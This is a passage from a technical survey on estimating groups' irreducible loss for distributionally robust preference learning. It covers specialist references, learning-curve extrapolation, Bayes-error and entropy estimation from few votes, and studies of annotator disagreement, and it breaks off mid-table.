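Language modelers were already subtracting reference losses. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren et al., 2019) trains for the worst mixture of topics such as news and reviews. Robust training on the raw log loss pushes a model towards equal loss on all topics, although some are much harder to predict. The paper therefore subtracts a baseline loss for each topic, so that the objective measures the model's divergence from that topic's distribution of text. *DoReMi* (Xie et al., 2023) uses the excess loss over a small reference model to decide how much of each kind of text to train on. *ProMix* (2026) does the same for robots that learn from demonstrations.

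*DoReMi* and *ProMix* both use a single reference model trained on all the data, like the shortcut that Zhang and colleagues mention. When the new model has a lower loss than the reference, *ProMix* keeps the negative difference, while *DoReMi* sets it to zero for each token. Setting negative differences to zero for each preference choice would be a mistake. Suppose that 60% of a group choose response 1, the reference model predicts 70%, and the new model correctly predicts 60%. The new model's average loss is 0.023 lower than the reference's. But its loss is 0.154 higher whenever someone chooses response 1, so if the gains on the other choices count as zero, the group appears to have an excess loss of 0.092. A developer should therefore average the differences over the group before setting any negative result to zero.

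### When a group has too little data

A specialist, a model trained for one group alone, gives a fair reference only if it has learned what the group wants. If it is trained on few recorded choices, it predicts poorly, so its loss on new choices is high and the developer subtracts too much. Konti and colleagues prove that this error cannot make the reference too low on average, because a trained model's average loss on people it has not seen is at least the lowest loss that models of its kind can reach. The error is usually larger for small groups, so they look more divided than they are.

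Suppose group A is small and its specialist predicts 69% instead of 90%. A's reference loss rises from 0.325 to 0.45, and calibrated DRO predicts 68% for both groups. The measured excess loss is then 0.013 for each group, so both look well served, but A's true excess loss is 0.138, ten times as high.

The breast-imaging data of Konti and colleagues probably contain a real example. One group has 73,040 exams with two X-ray views each, and another has 65 exams with the same two views plus a third. If both groups came from the same population, the extra view could not raise the best achievable loss, yet the estimated reference loss is 0.897 for the small group and 0.624 for the large one. Differences between the patients, or chance in so few exams, might explain part of the gap.

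Zhang and colleagues' proof that the bias from half-trained specialists stays under control depends on their method continually drawing new examples, which a group with 200 recorded choices can't provide. Even sizable datasets may be too small to divide. When Chen and colleagues fitted a separate classifier for each group, both groups' error rates rose.

### Borrowing data from other groups

One remedy is to train the specialist on everyone's data but evaluate it only on its own group. Słowik and Bottou suggest giving the group's data weight 1 and all other data a smaller weight, which the developer adjusts to minimize the loss on held-out choices from the group. If the other groups' data doesn't help, the best weight is close to zero, and the specialist does almost as well as if it had been trained on its own group alone. But the method needs enough data from the group to compare different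 weights.

Konti and colleagues compare 14 candidates for each group. Some learn from the group alone, some learn from all groups, and one ignores the inputs and always predicts the average outcome. They choose the candidate with the lowest loss on one part of the data and measure its loss on another, because the loss used for selection is partly due to chance and would make the reference too low. They also cap the reference at the loss of the candidate that always predicts the average. For preferences, a developer can always cap it at 0.693 nats, the loss from predicting 50% every time.

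A reference that is too high hides neglect, so they then subtract a safety margin equal to half the width of a confidence interval, which is larger for small groups. Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment for group size has a similar effect because it adds a penalty to the losses of small groups.

Too large a margin also causes problems. In heart-disease data from four hospitals, the margin cut the reference loss for the Swiss hospital, which had 123 patients, from 0.238 to 0.076. Without the other parts of Konti and colleagues' method, training on excess loss gave a worst excess of 0.276, compared with 0.197 for group DRO. They attribute this to the unreliable references. But excess-loss training had the lower worst-group loss, 0.558 against 0.589, so each method did worse than the other on the quantity it was minimizing. With hospitals this small, training on either objective did little to control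 results for new patients.

References helped more in simulations, where the true minimum losses were known. With groups of 4,000, 1,000, 250 and 100 patients, the worst regret averaged 0.39 for excess-loss training and 0.51 for group DRO. The largest group had the least informative tests, so group DRO concentrated on a loss that could hardly fall. With 20,000 patients in the largest group and 30 in the smallest, the two methods performed about equally, because the smallest group then had both the highest loss and the highest regret.

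Konti and colleagues chose noise levels that made the groups' minimum losses differ by 0.86 nats, more than is possible for a choice between two responses. In health survey data from 17,005 American adults, the estimated minimum losses differed by only 0.04, and the worst group's excess loss was 0.264 with excess-loss training and 0.275 with group DRO. For preferences, too, the gain from excess-loss training must depend on whether the difference between the groups' minimum losses is larger than the error in the reference losses.

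### Extrapolating the learning curve

Another remedy is to estimate what the specialist would achieve with more data. Chen and colleagues train models on subsets of increasing size and fit a curve to each group's error:

$$\text{error}(n) = \alpha\, n^{-\beta} + \delta$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how fast the error falls. The constant $\delta$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, which is what a reference should measure.

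Chen and colleagues warn that $\delta$ is hard to estimate because the part of the loss that shrinks with more data usually dominates at realistic dataset sizes. Suppose a group's preference loss is 0.600 with 1,000 pairs, 0.550 with 2,000 and 0.515 with 4,000. The second improvement is 70% of the first, and if that ratio holds for each further doubling, the loss levels off at 0.433. If the last measurement were 0.510, the limit would be 0.350, and if it were 0.520, the limit would be 0.475. An error of 0.005 in the last measurement therefore moves the reference loss by up to 0.083.

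The curves are more dependable for showing whether a gap between groups is closing. Chen and colleagues used census records of 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Their model missed 45% of the high-earning women and 39% of the high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in missed high earners by 40%, and extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data gives a gap of about 4 percentage points. For wrongly predicting a high income, the extrapolated gap is about 8 points, with a higher error rate for men.

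They also predicted book ratings from review text. The average squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men, and the curves suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might close the gap completely. A developer who used each gender's current error as its reference loss would have excused a gap that more data might close.

### Bias, variance and noise

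Chen and colleagues divide a group's expected error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error of the best possible predictor. To define bias and variance, they imagine training many models on different samples of the same size. The typical prediction is the average of these models' predictions, or their majority vote when the loss counts errors. Bias measures how far the typical prediction is from the best one, and variance measures how far a single trained model's prediction is from the typical one. When the loss counts errors, variance reduces the error wherever the majority vote is wrong, because differing from the vote helps there.

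The best-in-class loss includes noise and any bias from the kind of model. The reference should not include variance, because variance depends on which examples happened to be in the training set. Variance is also the easiest part to measure, since a developer can resample the data, retrain the model and see how much the predictions change.

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 101 models on resampled versions of COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. For nearly a quarter of the people in the test set, the models split about evenly, so the prediction depended on which model was used. Once Cooper and colleagues accounted for this arbitrariness, most of the common fairness benchmarks they tested were close to fair before they applied any fairness method. A gap between groups in one trained model may therefore come from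 variance alone.

For log loss, averaging the models' predicted probabilities removes part of the variance. Suppose 90% of a group choose response 1, half of the retrained specialists predict 97%, and the other half predict 70%. Their average loss is 0.410. Their average prediction, 83.5%, has a loss of 0.342, much closer to the irreducible loss of 0.325. Because the logarithm is concave, the loss of the average prediction never exceeds the average loss. A group whose specialists disagree should therefore get the ensemble's loss as its reference.

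Noise is much harder to estimate. For the census data, Chen and colleagues compared several methods of bounding the lowest possible error rate. One method, based on each person's nearest neighbors in the data, gave a range of 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, which suggests that men's incomes are harder to predict from these records. Another, based on the Bhattacharyya distance between the two income classes, gave 0.1% to 4.0% for men and 0.1% to 2.7% for women. The two ranges for men do not overlap, so at least one is wrong. Datasets with several votes on the same comparison avoid some of these difficulties.

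### Irreducible given what information?

Chen and colleagues treat noise as the effect of unrecorded variables, so the right reference loss for a group can fall when a developer records more about its members.

Konti and colleagues prove that extra tests can't raise a group's best achievable loss. When two groups come from the same population but one has more tests, any predictor for the group with fewer tests can also be used for the other group by ignoring the extra tests, and its expected loss is the same. The best predictor for the group with more tests is therefore at least as good.

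The same reasoning applies to giving a language model context about its users. In an earlier example, half of a group chose response 1 with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. Suppose a service has a history of past choices that reveals the type of some members, but has no history for the others. The lowest achievable loss is 0.468 for members with a history and 0.673 for those without. Group DRO would concentrate on the members without a history, although their loss can't fall without more information. Calibrated DRO would find no excess loss in either group once both reached their minimum. Neither method would identify the remedy, which is to ask the remaining members what they like.

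A developer should therefore estimate two reference losses for a group, one with the information the model has now and one with the information it could reasonably obtain. In this example, the difference is 0.205 nats, which is how much the reference loss would fall if the developer asked users for the extra information. A developer could always record more, since a person's mood or the time of day may also affect a choice. In practice, the limit depends on what users are willing to share.

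To decide what to ask, Chen and colleagues look for subgroups with an unusually large error gap. Among executives and managers in the census data, their model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men, compared with 54% and 46% in other occupations. They suggest that the recorded variables may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that finer job categories could help.

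The proof has limits in practice. People who fill in a profile may differ from people who don't, so the assumption of a single population can fail. Extra information may also be useless, and then the optimal losses are equal. Finally, the proof applies to the best predictor. A model trained on few examples can do worse with more inputs because it learns accidental patterns.

A specialist also has the user's group label, which a deployed model may lack. Without that label, no training method can bring both excess losses in the table above to zero.

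### Aleatoric and epistemic discrimination

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, make a similar split for classifiers that must satisfy a fairness rule. One such rule is equalized odds, which limits how much error rates may differ between groups among people with the same true outcome. Aleatoric discrimination is the shortfall in accuracy that remains under the rule, because of the data, even if the designer knows the data distribution exactly. Epistemic discrimination is the gap between an actual classifier's accuracy and the best achievable under the rule, and it comes from the choice of model and training method. Aleatoric discrimination corresponds roughly to irreducible loss and epistemic discrimination to excess loss, although Wang and colleagues measure overall accuracy under a constraint instead of a separate loss for each group.

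They describe each classifier by a small table that gives the probability of each prediction for each group and true outcome, so they don't have to search through every possible classifier. Finding the best table is a convex problem, and their algorithm repeatedly adds conditions that any real classifier must meet. This gives an upper bound on accuracy, while existing fairness methods show what is achievable. On the census data and COMPAS, the best existing methods came very close to the bound, which leaves little epistemic discrimination to remove.

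We can learn little about small groups from this result, because Wang and colleagues trained and tested on the same data to eliminate sampling error. Their other experiment is more relevant to the choice of a reference. They erased 10% of the recorded values for one group and 10%, 50% or 70% for the other, then filled the gaps with the most common value. As the second group lost more information, both the limit and the accuracy of the fairness methods fell. An estimate of that group's lowest possible loss would have risen, although nothing about the people had changed.

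### When bad data raise the reference

Wang and colleagues still use the word "discrimination" for the part that no training method can remove, whereas calibrated DRO subtracts it. One objection to subtracting it is that a high reference loss may result from careless data collection, in which case the subtraction excuses the harm.

Suppose that 90% of a group prefer response 1, but a confusing translation of the instructions makes annotators record the wrong answer in 20% of cases. The data then show 74% for response 1. A perfect specialist for these data has a loss of 0.573, and a shared model that also predicts 74% has no excess loss. Measured against the group's true preferences, that model has an excess loss of 0.081. None of the remedies above would reveal this excess loss, because the reference loss would still be 0.573 with more data of the same kind, help from other groups with the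 same faulty instructions, or a longer learning curve.

Słowik and Bottou discuss a similar case, in which one group's photographs come from bad cameras. Plain group DRO then trains almost entirely for that group, which improves its results little and makes everyone else's nearly as bad. They conclude that a higher reference loss may be necessary during training, but that the real solution is to fix the data collection. This answers the objection for training, because giving bad photographs more weight does not improve their quality. In the faulty translation example, even a model trained only for the affected group would predict 74%.

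The answer works only if someone carries out step 3 of the recipe and judges the reference losses. A report that gives only excess losses leaves out the numbers needed for that judgment. The problem can also get worse over time. If poorly served users leave, their group supplies less data, which makes its specialist less accurate and raises its reference loss. Calibrated DRO then gives the group even less weight.

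A high reference loss can come from disagreement among the people or from poor records. A developer can find out which by collecting a small sample again more carefully, for example with corrected instructions and more time for each comparison, and estimating the reference loss on the new choices. If it falls well below 0.573, the original data were poor, and the group was neglected before training began.

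## Statistical estimation: irreducible loss from several judgments per item

When several members of a group judge the same comparison, a developer can estimate the group's irreducible loss from their votes, without training a specialist model. The estimate is good with fifty votes per comparison. But preference datasets that collect more than one vote per comparison usually have only three to five, and with so few votes the simplest formulas make divided groups look much more united than they are.

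### Bayes error from soft labels

Let $p$ again be the probability that a member of the group chooses response 1. The lowest possible error rate on that comparison is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, and the group's Bayes error is the mean of this smaller probability over all its comparisons. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate it by averaging over a sample of $n$ comparisons with soft labels $p_i$:

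$$\widehat{\text{Bayes error}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(p_i,\, 1-p_i)$$

This estimator is unbiased, and for 1,000 comparisons its error is at most 0.021 with 95% probability. It uses neither a model nor the text of the prompts and responses, so a company could apply it to judgments of private conversations after deleting the conversations themselves.

Soft labels are not observed directly, so in practice the share of votes for response 1 replaces them, which biases the estimated Bayes error. With only one vote per comparison, the share is always 0 or 1, so the estimated Bayes error is zero for every group.

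Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, worked out how fast the bias shrinks. It comes entirely from occasions when most of the votes go against the group's majority, because the estimator then counts the wrong side as the minority. The bias is never upward, and with $m$ votes on a comparison its size is at most

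$$\min\left\{\frac{p(1-p)}{m\,|2p-1|},\; \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2m}}\right\}$$

For clear comparisons, the first expression is smaller and shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. Near a tie, the second is smaller and shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$.

Their example is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, divided into animals and everything else. For 10,000 test images with about 50 votes each, the earlier bound by Ishida and colleagues allowed a bias of 0.557, which is more than the largest possible Bayes error. The new bound is 0.00276, because the best classifier's error rate of 0.05% implies that nearly all the images are clear. For preference data, if the best known model has an error rate of 30% and each comparison has four votes, the same formula gives 0.627, which is too large to rule anything out.

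Two later papers extend the method to other measures of error. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, estimate the lowest balanced error rate, which averages the error rates of the two classes. If a developer shows the two responses in random order, response 1 and response 2 each win half the time, and the balanced rate equals the ordinary one. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) allows mistakes to count more for some groups than for others. The cutoff for predicting response 1 then differs from 50% and depends on the data, which makes the estimators biased.

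### Four votes

The bias is easy to calculate exactly when there are few votes. Suppose 60% of a group prefer response 1, and four members vote. They are unanimous with probability 0.155, split three to one with probability 0.499, and split evenly with probability 0.346. The corresponding estimates of the Bayes error are 0, 0.25 and 0.5, which average 0.298, below the true value of 0.4. The estimated entropies are 0, 0.562 and 0.693, which average 0.520, below the true value of 0.673.

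A model that correctly predicts 60% for this group has a loss of 0.673. Subtracting 0.520 leaves an apparent excess loss of 0.153. That is larger than the 0.116 for group A in the first example, which the model did neglect.

The cause is a kind of overfitting. The observed share fits those particular votes better than any other prediction, including the true share. More comparisons do not help, since 10,000 comparisons with four votes each still give 0.520, only more precisely.

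| Votes per comparison | Bayes error, 60/40 split | Bayes error, 90/10 split | Entropy, 60/40 split | Entropy, 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.240 | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.172 |
| 4 | 0.298 | 0.098 | 0.520 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.298 | 0.098 | 0.556 | 0.219 |
| 50 | 0.395 | 0.100 | 0.663 | 0.315 |
| True value | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.673 | 0.325 |

Oddly, a fifth vote does nothing for the average estimate of the Bayes error.

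For the 90/10 split, three votes are nearly enough to estimate the Bayes error, as the analysis by Ushio and colleagues would suggest, but even with four votes the entropy estimate is more than a third too low. The share of $m$ votes varies around $p$ with variance $p(1-p)/m$, and the entropy curve bends downward at a rate of $1/\big(p(1-p)\big)$. The bias is roughly half their product, or $1/(2m)$, whatever the value of $p$, except in near-unanimous comparisons, where the approximation fails with so few votes. A developer using log loss therefore can't rely on clear comparisons to make the bias small.

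### Unequal numbers of votes

A bias common to all groups would not change the solution of calibrated DRO. But the bias depends on the number of votes, which often varies. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a comparison of human and machine labels for hate speech on TikTok, has between three and six annotators for each of its 1,200 evaluation items. Suppose one group's comparisons have three votes each and another's have six, and a model predicts both groups perfectly:

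| | True entropy | Votes | Estimated entropy | Apparent excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 group | 0.673 | 3 | 0.458 | 0.215 |
| 70/30 group | 0.611 | 6 | 0.514 | 0.097 |

The more divided group looks less divided, and the estimated Bayes errors are also in the wrong order, at 0.240 and 0.273 instead of 0.4 and 0.3. Calibrated DRO with these references would put its weight on the 60/40 group, although neither group's loss can be reduced. Small groups are especially prone to this error because they have fewer members to ask.

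Drawing three votes at random from each of the second group's comparisons restores the order, but the estimates, 0.458 and 0.401, are both still far too low.

A developer can bound the irreducible loss using the vote shares and the loss of an undertrained specialist. If the votes and the choices come from the same people under the same conditions, the average entropy of the vote shares is a lower bound and the specialist's loss is an upper bound, apart from sampling error.

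### Two raters and squared loss

Squared loss avoids the bias altogether. Count a choice of response 1 as 1 and a choice of response 2 as 0. As in the coin example, the expected squared distance between a choice and a prediction $q$ is the excess loss plus the irreducible loss:

$$(p-q)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Two different members of the group disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, since either one can be the one who chooses response 1. Half the rate at which two raters disagree is therefore an unbiased estimate of the irreducible squared loss, and it requires only two votes per comparison. If there are $m$ votes and $k$ of them are for response 1, averaging over all pairs of raters gives

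$$\frac{k(m-k)}{m(m-1)}$$

With a 60/40 split and four votes, the estimate is 0, 0.25 or 0.333, and its average over repeated samples is exactly the true value of 0.24. Unequal numbers of votes make some estimates noisier than others but do not bias them.

In the first example, 90% of group A and 60% of group B choose response 1, while the model predicts 70% for A and 60% for B. Two raters from A disagree 18% of the time and two from B 48% of the time. The irreducible squared loss is half the disagreement rate, or 0.09 for A and 0.24 for B. The model's squared loss is 0.13 for A and 0.24 for B. Its excess loss is therefore 0.04 for A and zero for B, which correctly identifies A as the neglected group.

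*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses X-rays to illustrate the value of a second opinion. Suppose a model gives each of a set of scans a 50% chance of showing a fracture that needs a cast. This could be because every scan is ambiguous, or because half clearly call for a cast, half clearly do not, and the model can't tell them apart. One doctor's opinion per scan can't distinguish these cases, but two independent opinions can, because the doctors would disagree about half the scans in the first case and almost none in the second. In preference learning, the first case corresponds to a group whose members disagree with each other, and the second to a group the model has neglected.

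The raters have to be drawn at random from the group and vote independently. Even then, the disagreement rate is the same whether members hold steady opposing views or each member wavers. Only repeated answers from the same person can tell these cases apart.

### Why log loss is harder

No estimate of the irreducible log loss from a fixed number of votes is unbiased for every $p$. The probability of each possible result of $m$ votes is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $m$, so the average value of any estimate is also such a polynomial. The irreducible squared loss, $p(1-p)$, has degree 2, so two votes are enough to estimate it without bias. The irreducible log loss is the entropy, which is not a polynomial. The Bayes error has no unbiased estimate either, because it has a kink at 50% and so is not a polynomial.

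Polynomials can still approximate entropy closely. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that entropy estimates can reach an error of $\epsilon$ with a number of votes per item that grows like $(1/\epsilon)^{1.39}$, so halving the error takes about 2.6 times as many votes. Estimating the frequencies of the different vote counts also requires many more comparisons, because the precision needed rises exponentially with the number of votes per item.

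The standard correction, from a 1955 paper by Miller, adds the missing $1/(2m)$ back to the estimate. With four votes this is 0.125, which raises the average for the 60/40 split from 0.520 to 0.645 and for the 90/10 split from 0.200 to 0.325. But it also adds 0.125 to comparisons on which the whole group agrees, where the estimate was already correct. If the developer corrects only comparisons with split votes, the estimates for unanimous groups are right again, but the averages fall to 0.626 for the 60/40 split and 0.243 for the 90/10 split.

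Smoothing has a similar problem. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* scores classifiers against a smoothed share, $(k+1)/(m+2)$, which is 83% for four unanimous votes. Entropy estimates based on this formula are 0.627 for the 60/40 split, 0.517 for the 90/10 split and 0.451 for a unanimous group. Using these estimates as reference losses would hide neglect of the groups that agree most.

Paninski (2003) warns that corrected entropy estimates can remain biased when data are scarce, and that standard confidence intervals drastically understate the error. The error can be large. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) estimated what share of a classifier's error is irreducible on the GoEmotions dataset, which averages 3.4 annotators per text. The estimates ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%, depending on the method. When Inoshita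 treated each emotion as a separate yes-or-no question, the estimated Bayes error was 0.0274 from raw vote shares, 0.0369 after one correction and 0.112 after another.

The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the error is irreducible. One check removes estimated annotation mistakes. Another splits the annotators of each text into two sets, one for estimating the lowest possible error and one for scoring the classifier, so that chance agreement among the same few votes can't influence both numbers. The gap between the low and high estimates of the lowest possible error was smaller with more annotators. It was about 0.10 for a coarse version of GoEmotions and 0.05 for a dataset with 8.5 annotators per text, although the two datasets differ in other ways too.

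### What three votes cannot distinguish

These disagreements between methods arise partly because the votes contain limited information. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) shows that with $t$ votes per item, the distribution of the votes depends only on the first $t$ moments of the distribution of shares, which are the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^t$. Adding more items therefore reveals nothing about the distribution of shares beyond these moments.

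Suppose every comparison in one group splits 90/10, while in another group 36% of comparisons split evenly and the rest are unanimous. The order of the responses is random in both. Two raters then agree 82% of the time in either group, and three raters are unanimous 73% of the time, so with up to three votes per comparison, the votes have the same distribution in both groups. But the first group has a Bayes error of 0.10 and an entropy of 0.325, while the second has a Bayes error of 0.18 and an entropy of 0.250. The second group is therefore noisier by Bayes error and the first by entropy, and three votes per comparison can't show which group is higher on either measure.

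These two groups are the extreme cases for their disagreement rate, which makes them useful. For a single comparison, entropy is at least $4\ln 2$ times $p(1-p)$, and it is a concave function of $p(1-p)$. If two raters disagree at rate $d$, it follows that

$$2d\ln 2 \;\le\; \text{irreducible log loss} \;\le\; H(p^*), \qquad p^*(1-p^*) = d/2$$

The gap between these limits is never more than 0.076 nats, and it is small for very divided groups. The limits are 0.250 and 0.325 for group A, where $d = 18\%$, and 0.665 and 0.673 for group B, where $d = 48\%$. The model's losses were 0.441 on A and 0.673 on B, so its excess loss is at least 0.116 for A and at most 0.008 for B. With enough comparisons, two votes on each can therefore show that the model neglects A and not B, even in log loss.

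Narrower limits require four or more votes. Tian and colleagues estimate the moments from the votes and then search for a distribution of shares that matches them. Given enough items with $t$ votes each, the error in the recovered distribution shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, compared with $1/\sqrt{t}$ for the raw vote shares. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) reaches the same rate by choosing the distribution under which the observed votes are most probable. No method can do better than $1/t$ in general. With four votes, every method has some case in which the recovered shares are off by more than 0.06 on average.

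### Soft labels from the wrong source

All these estimates assume that the votes come from the same process as the choices the model has to predict. They can be wrong otherwise, as happened with the CIFAR-10 photographs. Ishida and colleagues took their soft labels from CIFAR-10H, a later project that collected about 50 votes on each test image. The estimated Bayes error was higher than the actual error of a Vision Transformer, a type of image classifier, in all four ways they divided the images into two classes.

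No classifier can beat the true Bayes error, except by luck on a finite test set, and too few votes would have made the estimate too low. Ishida and colleagues blame a difference in labeling. The original labels came mainly from the search terms that had found the full-size images, whereas the CIFAR-10H annotators saw only versions of 32 by 32 pixels and were less certain. When the researchers scored the transformer on labels drawn from the CIFAR-10H votes, its error was equal to the estimate or slightly above it. (The bound of 0.00276 is thus too optimistic for the CIFAR-10H votes, since it relies on the transformer's error on the original labels.)

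Preference data can have the same mismatch. If hurried crowd workers supply the votes and users supply the choices, the workers' extra disagreement raises the reference loss and hides neglect. The simplest precaution is to collect the votes and the choices used to measure the model's loss from the same people, under the same instructions.

When that is impossible, a developer can try to correct the soft labels. A natural requirement is calibration: among comparisons with a soft label of 70%, for example, people should choose response 1 in 70% of cases. Ushio and colleagues show that calibration is not enough. Suppose a group unanimously prefers response 1 in half its comparisons and response 2 in the other half. A soft label of 50% for every comparison is perfectly calibrated, but it gives an estimated Bayes error of 0.5 when the true value is zero.

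Pooling votes from similar comparisons carries the same risk. *Data-Driven Estimation of the False Positive Rate of the Bayes Binary Classifier* (Jeong, Cardone and Dytso, 2024) replaces each noisy label with an average over nearby items and proves that the estimate converges as data accumulate and the neighborhoods shrink. This could help with datasets that have one vote per comparison. With limited data, though, a neighborhood can contain both 90/10 and 10/90 splits. If these average to 50%, the estimated entropy is 0.693 instead of 0.325.

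Isotonic calibration, the method that Ushio and colleagues recommend, requires soft labels in the right order and one genuine choice per comparison:

1. Sort the comparisons by soft label.
2. Replace the labels by the sequence of probabilities that never decreases and is closest, in squared distance, to the genuine choices.
3. Average the smaller probabilities as before.

If the distorted labels are an increasing function of the true ones, the estimate of the Bayes error is off by an amount of order $n^{-1/3}$. The labels can be far too cautious or too confident, as long as a comparison with a higher true share always has a higher label. Random noise in the labels adds a term proportional to its standard deviation. For an average of four votes, that standard deviation can be as large as 0.25, so the guarantee is weak with so few votes.

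Ushio and colleagues compared calibration methods without knowing the true Bayes error by adding known amounts of label noise and checking whether the estimates rose accordingly. On Fashion-MNIST, a clothing photo dataset, isotonic calibration had a penalty of 0.0024, compared with 0.088 for beta calibration, a common alternative. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve, also did well on most datasets.

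Ushio and colleagues also mention that language models are biased annotators. A developer can collect a hundred votes per comparison from a language model at little cost, which nearly eliminates the bias from having few votes. But the resulting vote share describes the language model's choices, and calibration can correct it only if the model ranks the comparisons in the same order as the group would.

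Suppose a language model chooses the more detailed response 80% of the time on every topic. In the group, 80% of members also choose the more detailed response to questions about work, but 80% choose the shorter response to everyday questions. If response 1 is always the detailed one and both topics are equally common, isotonic calibration turns every label into 50%. The estimated irreducible loss is then 0.693, while the true value is 0.500. A model that predicts 50% for everything would therefore appear to have no excess loss for this group, although its true excess loss is 0.193.

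### How many votes and comparisons

More comparisons reduce random error, and more votes per comparison reduce bias. For the plain Bayes-error estimator, Ushio and colleagues bound the total error with 95% probability by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2m}}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $m$ the number of votes on each. The second term does not shrink as $n$ grows. For uncorrected entropy, bringing the usual bias of $1/(2m)$ down to 0.01 nats takes 50 votes per comparison.

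Irreducible squared loss takes much less data to estimate. A developer can find out whether one of two groups is more divided by comparing their disagreement rates. Detecting the difference between a 60/40 and a 70/30 split with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 1,100 comparisons per group, with two votes on each comparison.

Finding out which group the model neglects can take even less. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two raters' choices and $q$ is the model's prediction, the product $(y_1-q)(y_2-q)$ has an average of exactly $(p-q)^2$, the excess squared loss. The developer averages this product over all pairs of raters and all comparisons. To detect that the model neglects group A more than group B, with the same 80% probability, the developer needs approximately these numbers for each group:

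| Votes per comparison | Comparisons | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 358 | 716 |
| 3 | 131 | 393 |
| 4 | 72 | 288 |
| 5 | 47 | 235 |

Extra votes are efficient because five raters form ten pairs. But the calculation assumes that all comparisons within a group have the same share and the same prediction. Real comparisons vary, and 47 of them can hardly represent everything a group uses a model for. Several hundred comparisons with two or three votes each are a safer choice. If the difference in excess loss were 0.01 instead of 0.04, the developer would need roughly sixteen times as many comparisons to detect it.

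The votes must also come from enough people. If the same five members of a group judge every comparison, the estimate describes those five, and adding more comparisons does not make it more representative of the group.

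## Annotation studies: who disagrees with whom, and about what

Vote counts show how divided a group is, but not why its members choose differently or whether the disagreement is between groups or within them. A developer's options for handling a high irreducible loss depend on both. Annotation researchers have studied these questions for years, mostly with toxicity and safety ratings and more recently with preference data.

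### Error or information?

The conventional view is that disagreement is error. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) describes how annotation projects try to minimize it, on the assumption that every item has one correct label. Under that assumption, majority voting makes sense. If three annotators each make mistakes 10% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

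Aroyo and Welty (2015) argue in *Truth Is a Lie* that "disagreement is not noise but signal." They asked crowd workers which relation a sentence expresses between two medical terms. Everyone agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expresses treatment. Workers disagreed about a sentence on using DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce, which only hints that antibiotics treat the disease. Their disagreement showed that the second sentence was vague. Aroyo and Welty add that detailed guidelines raise agreement without raising quality, because they push annotators into choices they may not believe in. In a preference dataset, such guidelines would lower the estimated irreducible loss without changing anyone's preferences.

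Even Aroyo and Welty discard some dissent. They label a worker low quality if that worker regularly disagrees with both the crowd as a whole and each of the other workers. This rule catches spammers, but it can also flag an annotator who is the only member of a minority in the pool.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested the two views. They showed pairs of sentences to 50 people each and asked how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. After cleaning, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. For each pair they fitted a single bell curve, which is what random error around one true answer would produce, and a mixture that could contain several, then compared how well each predicted ten held-back ratings. In 20% of the pairs, the mixture had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight, and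 the held-back ratings generally confirmed such clusters. Most pairs had one consensus, so each view is right about some of the items.

When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed people single words, then sentences, then whole paragraphs, the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56, so missing context did not explain the splits. Giving annotators more information can raise the irreducible loss because it changes their choices, whereas giving a predictor more information cannot. Longer texts are also more tiring to judge, so some of the increase may come from carelessness.

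Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025 and side with Aroyo and Welty, calling the pursuit of agreement a "consensus trap." *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a difficulty for both sides. Some answers express a stable preference, some express a weak one that depends on how the question is asked, and some express no preference at all. When annotators have no preference, a split vote reflects neither a mistake nor a difference in taste.

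### What people disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the individual votes behind two preference datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons, each judged by four annotators, who say which response they prefer and whether it is slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 comparisons, each judged by three to five annotators, who score both responses from 1 to 5, so the difference between the scores gives the preference. The paper calls a comparison diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 are diverging.

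These figures are less dramatic than they sound. If annotators split 90/10 on every comparison, a group of four would still disagree on 34% of them. Sharp conflict, in which some annotators significantly prefer one response and others significantly prefer the other, is less common, occurring in 11% of comparisons in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers read 100 diverging comparisons from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. A comparison can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

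| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
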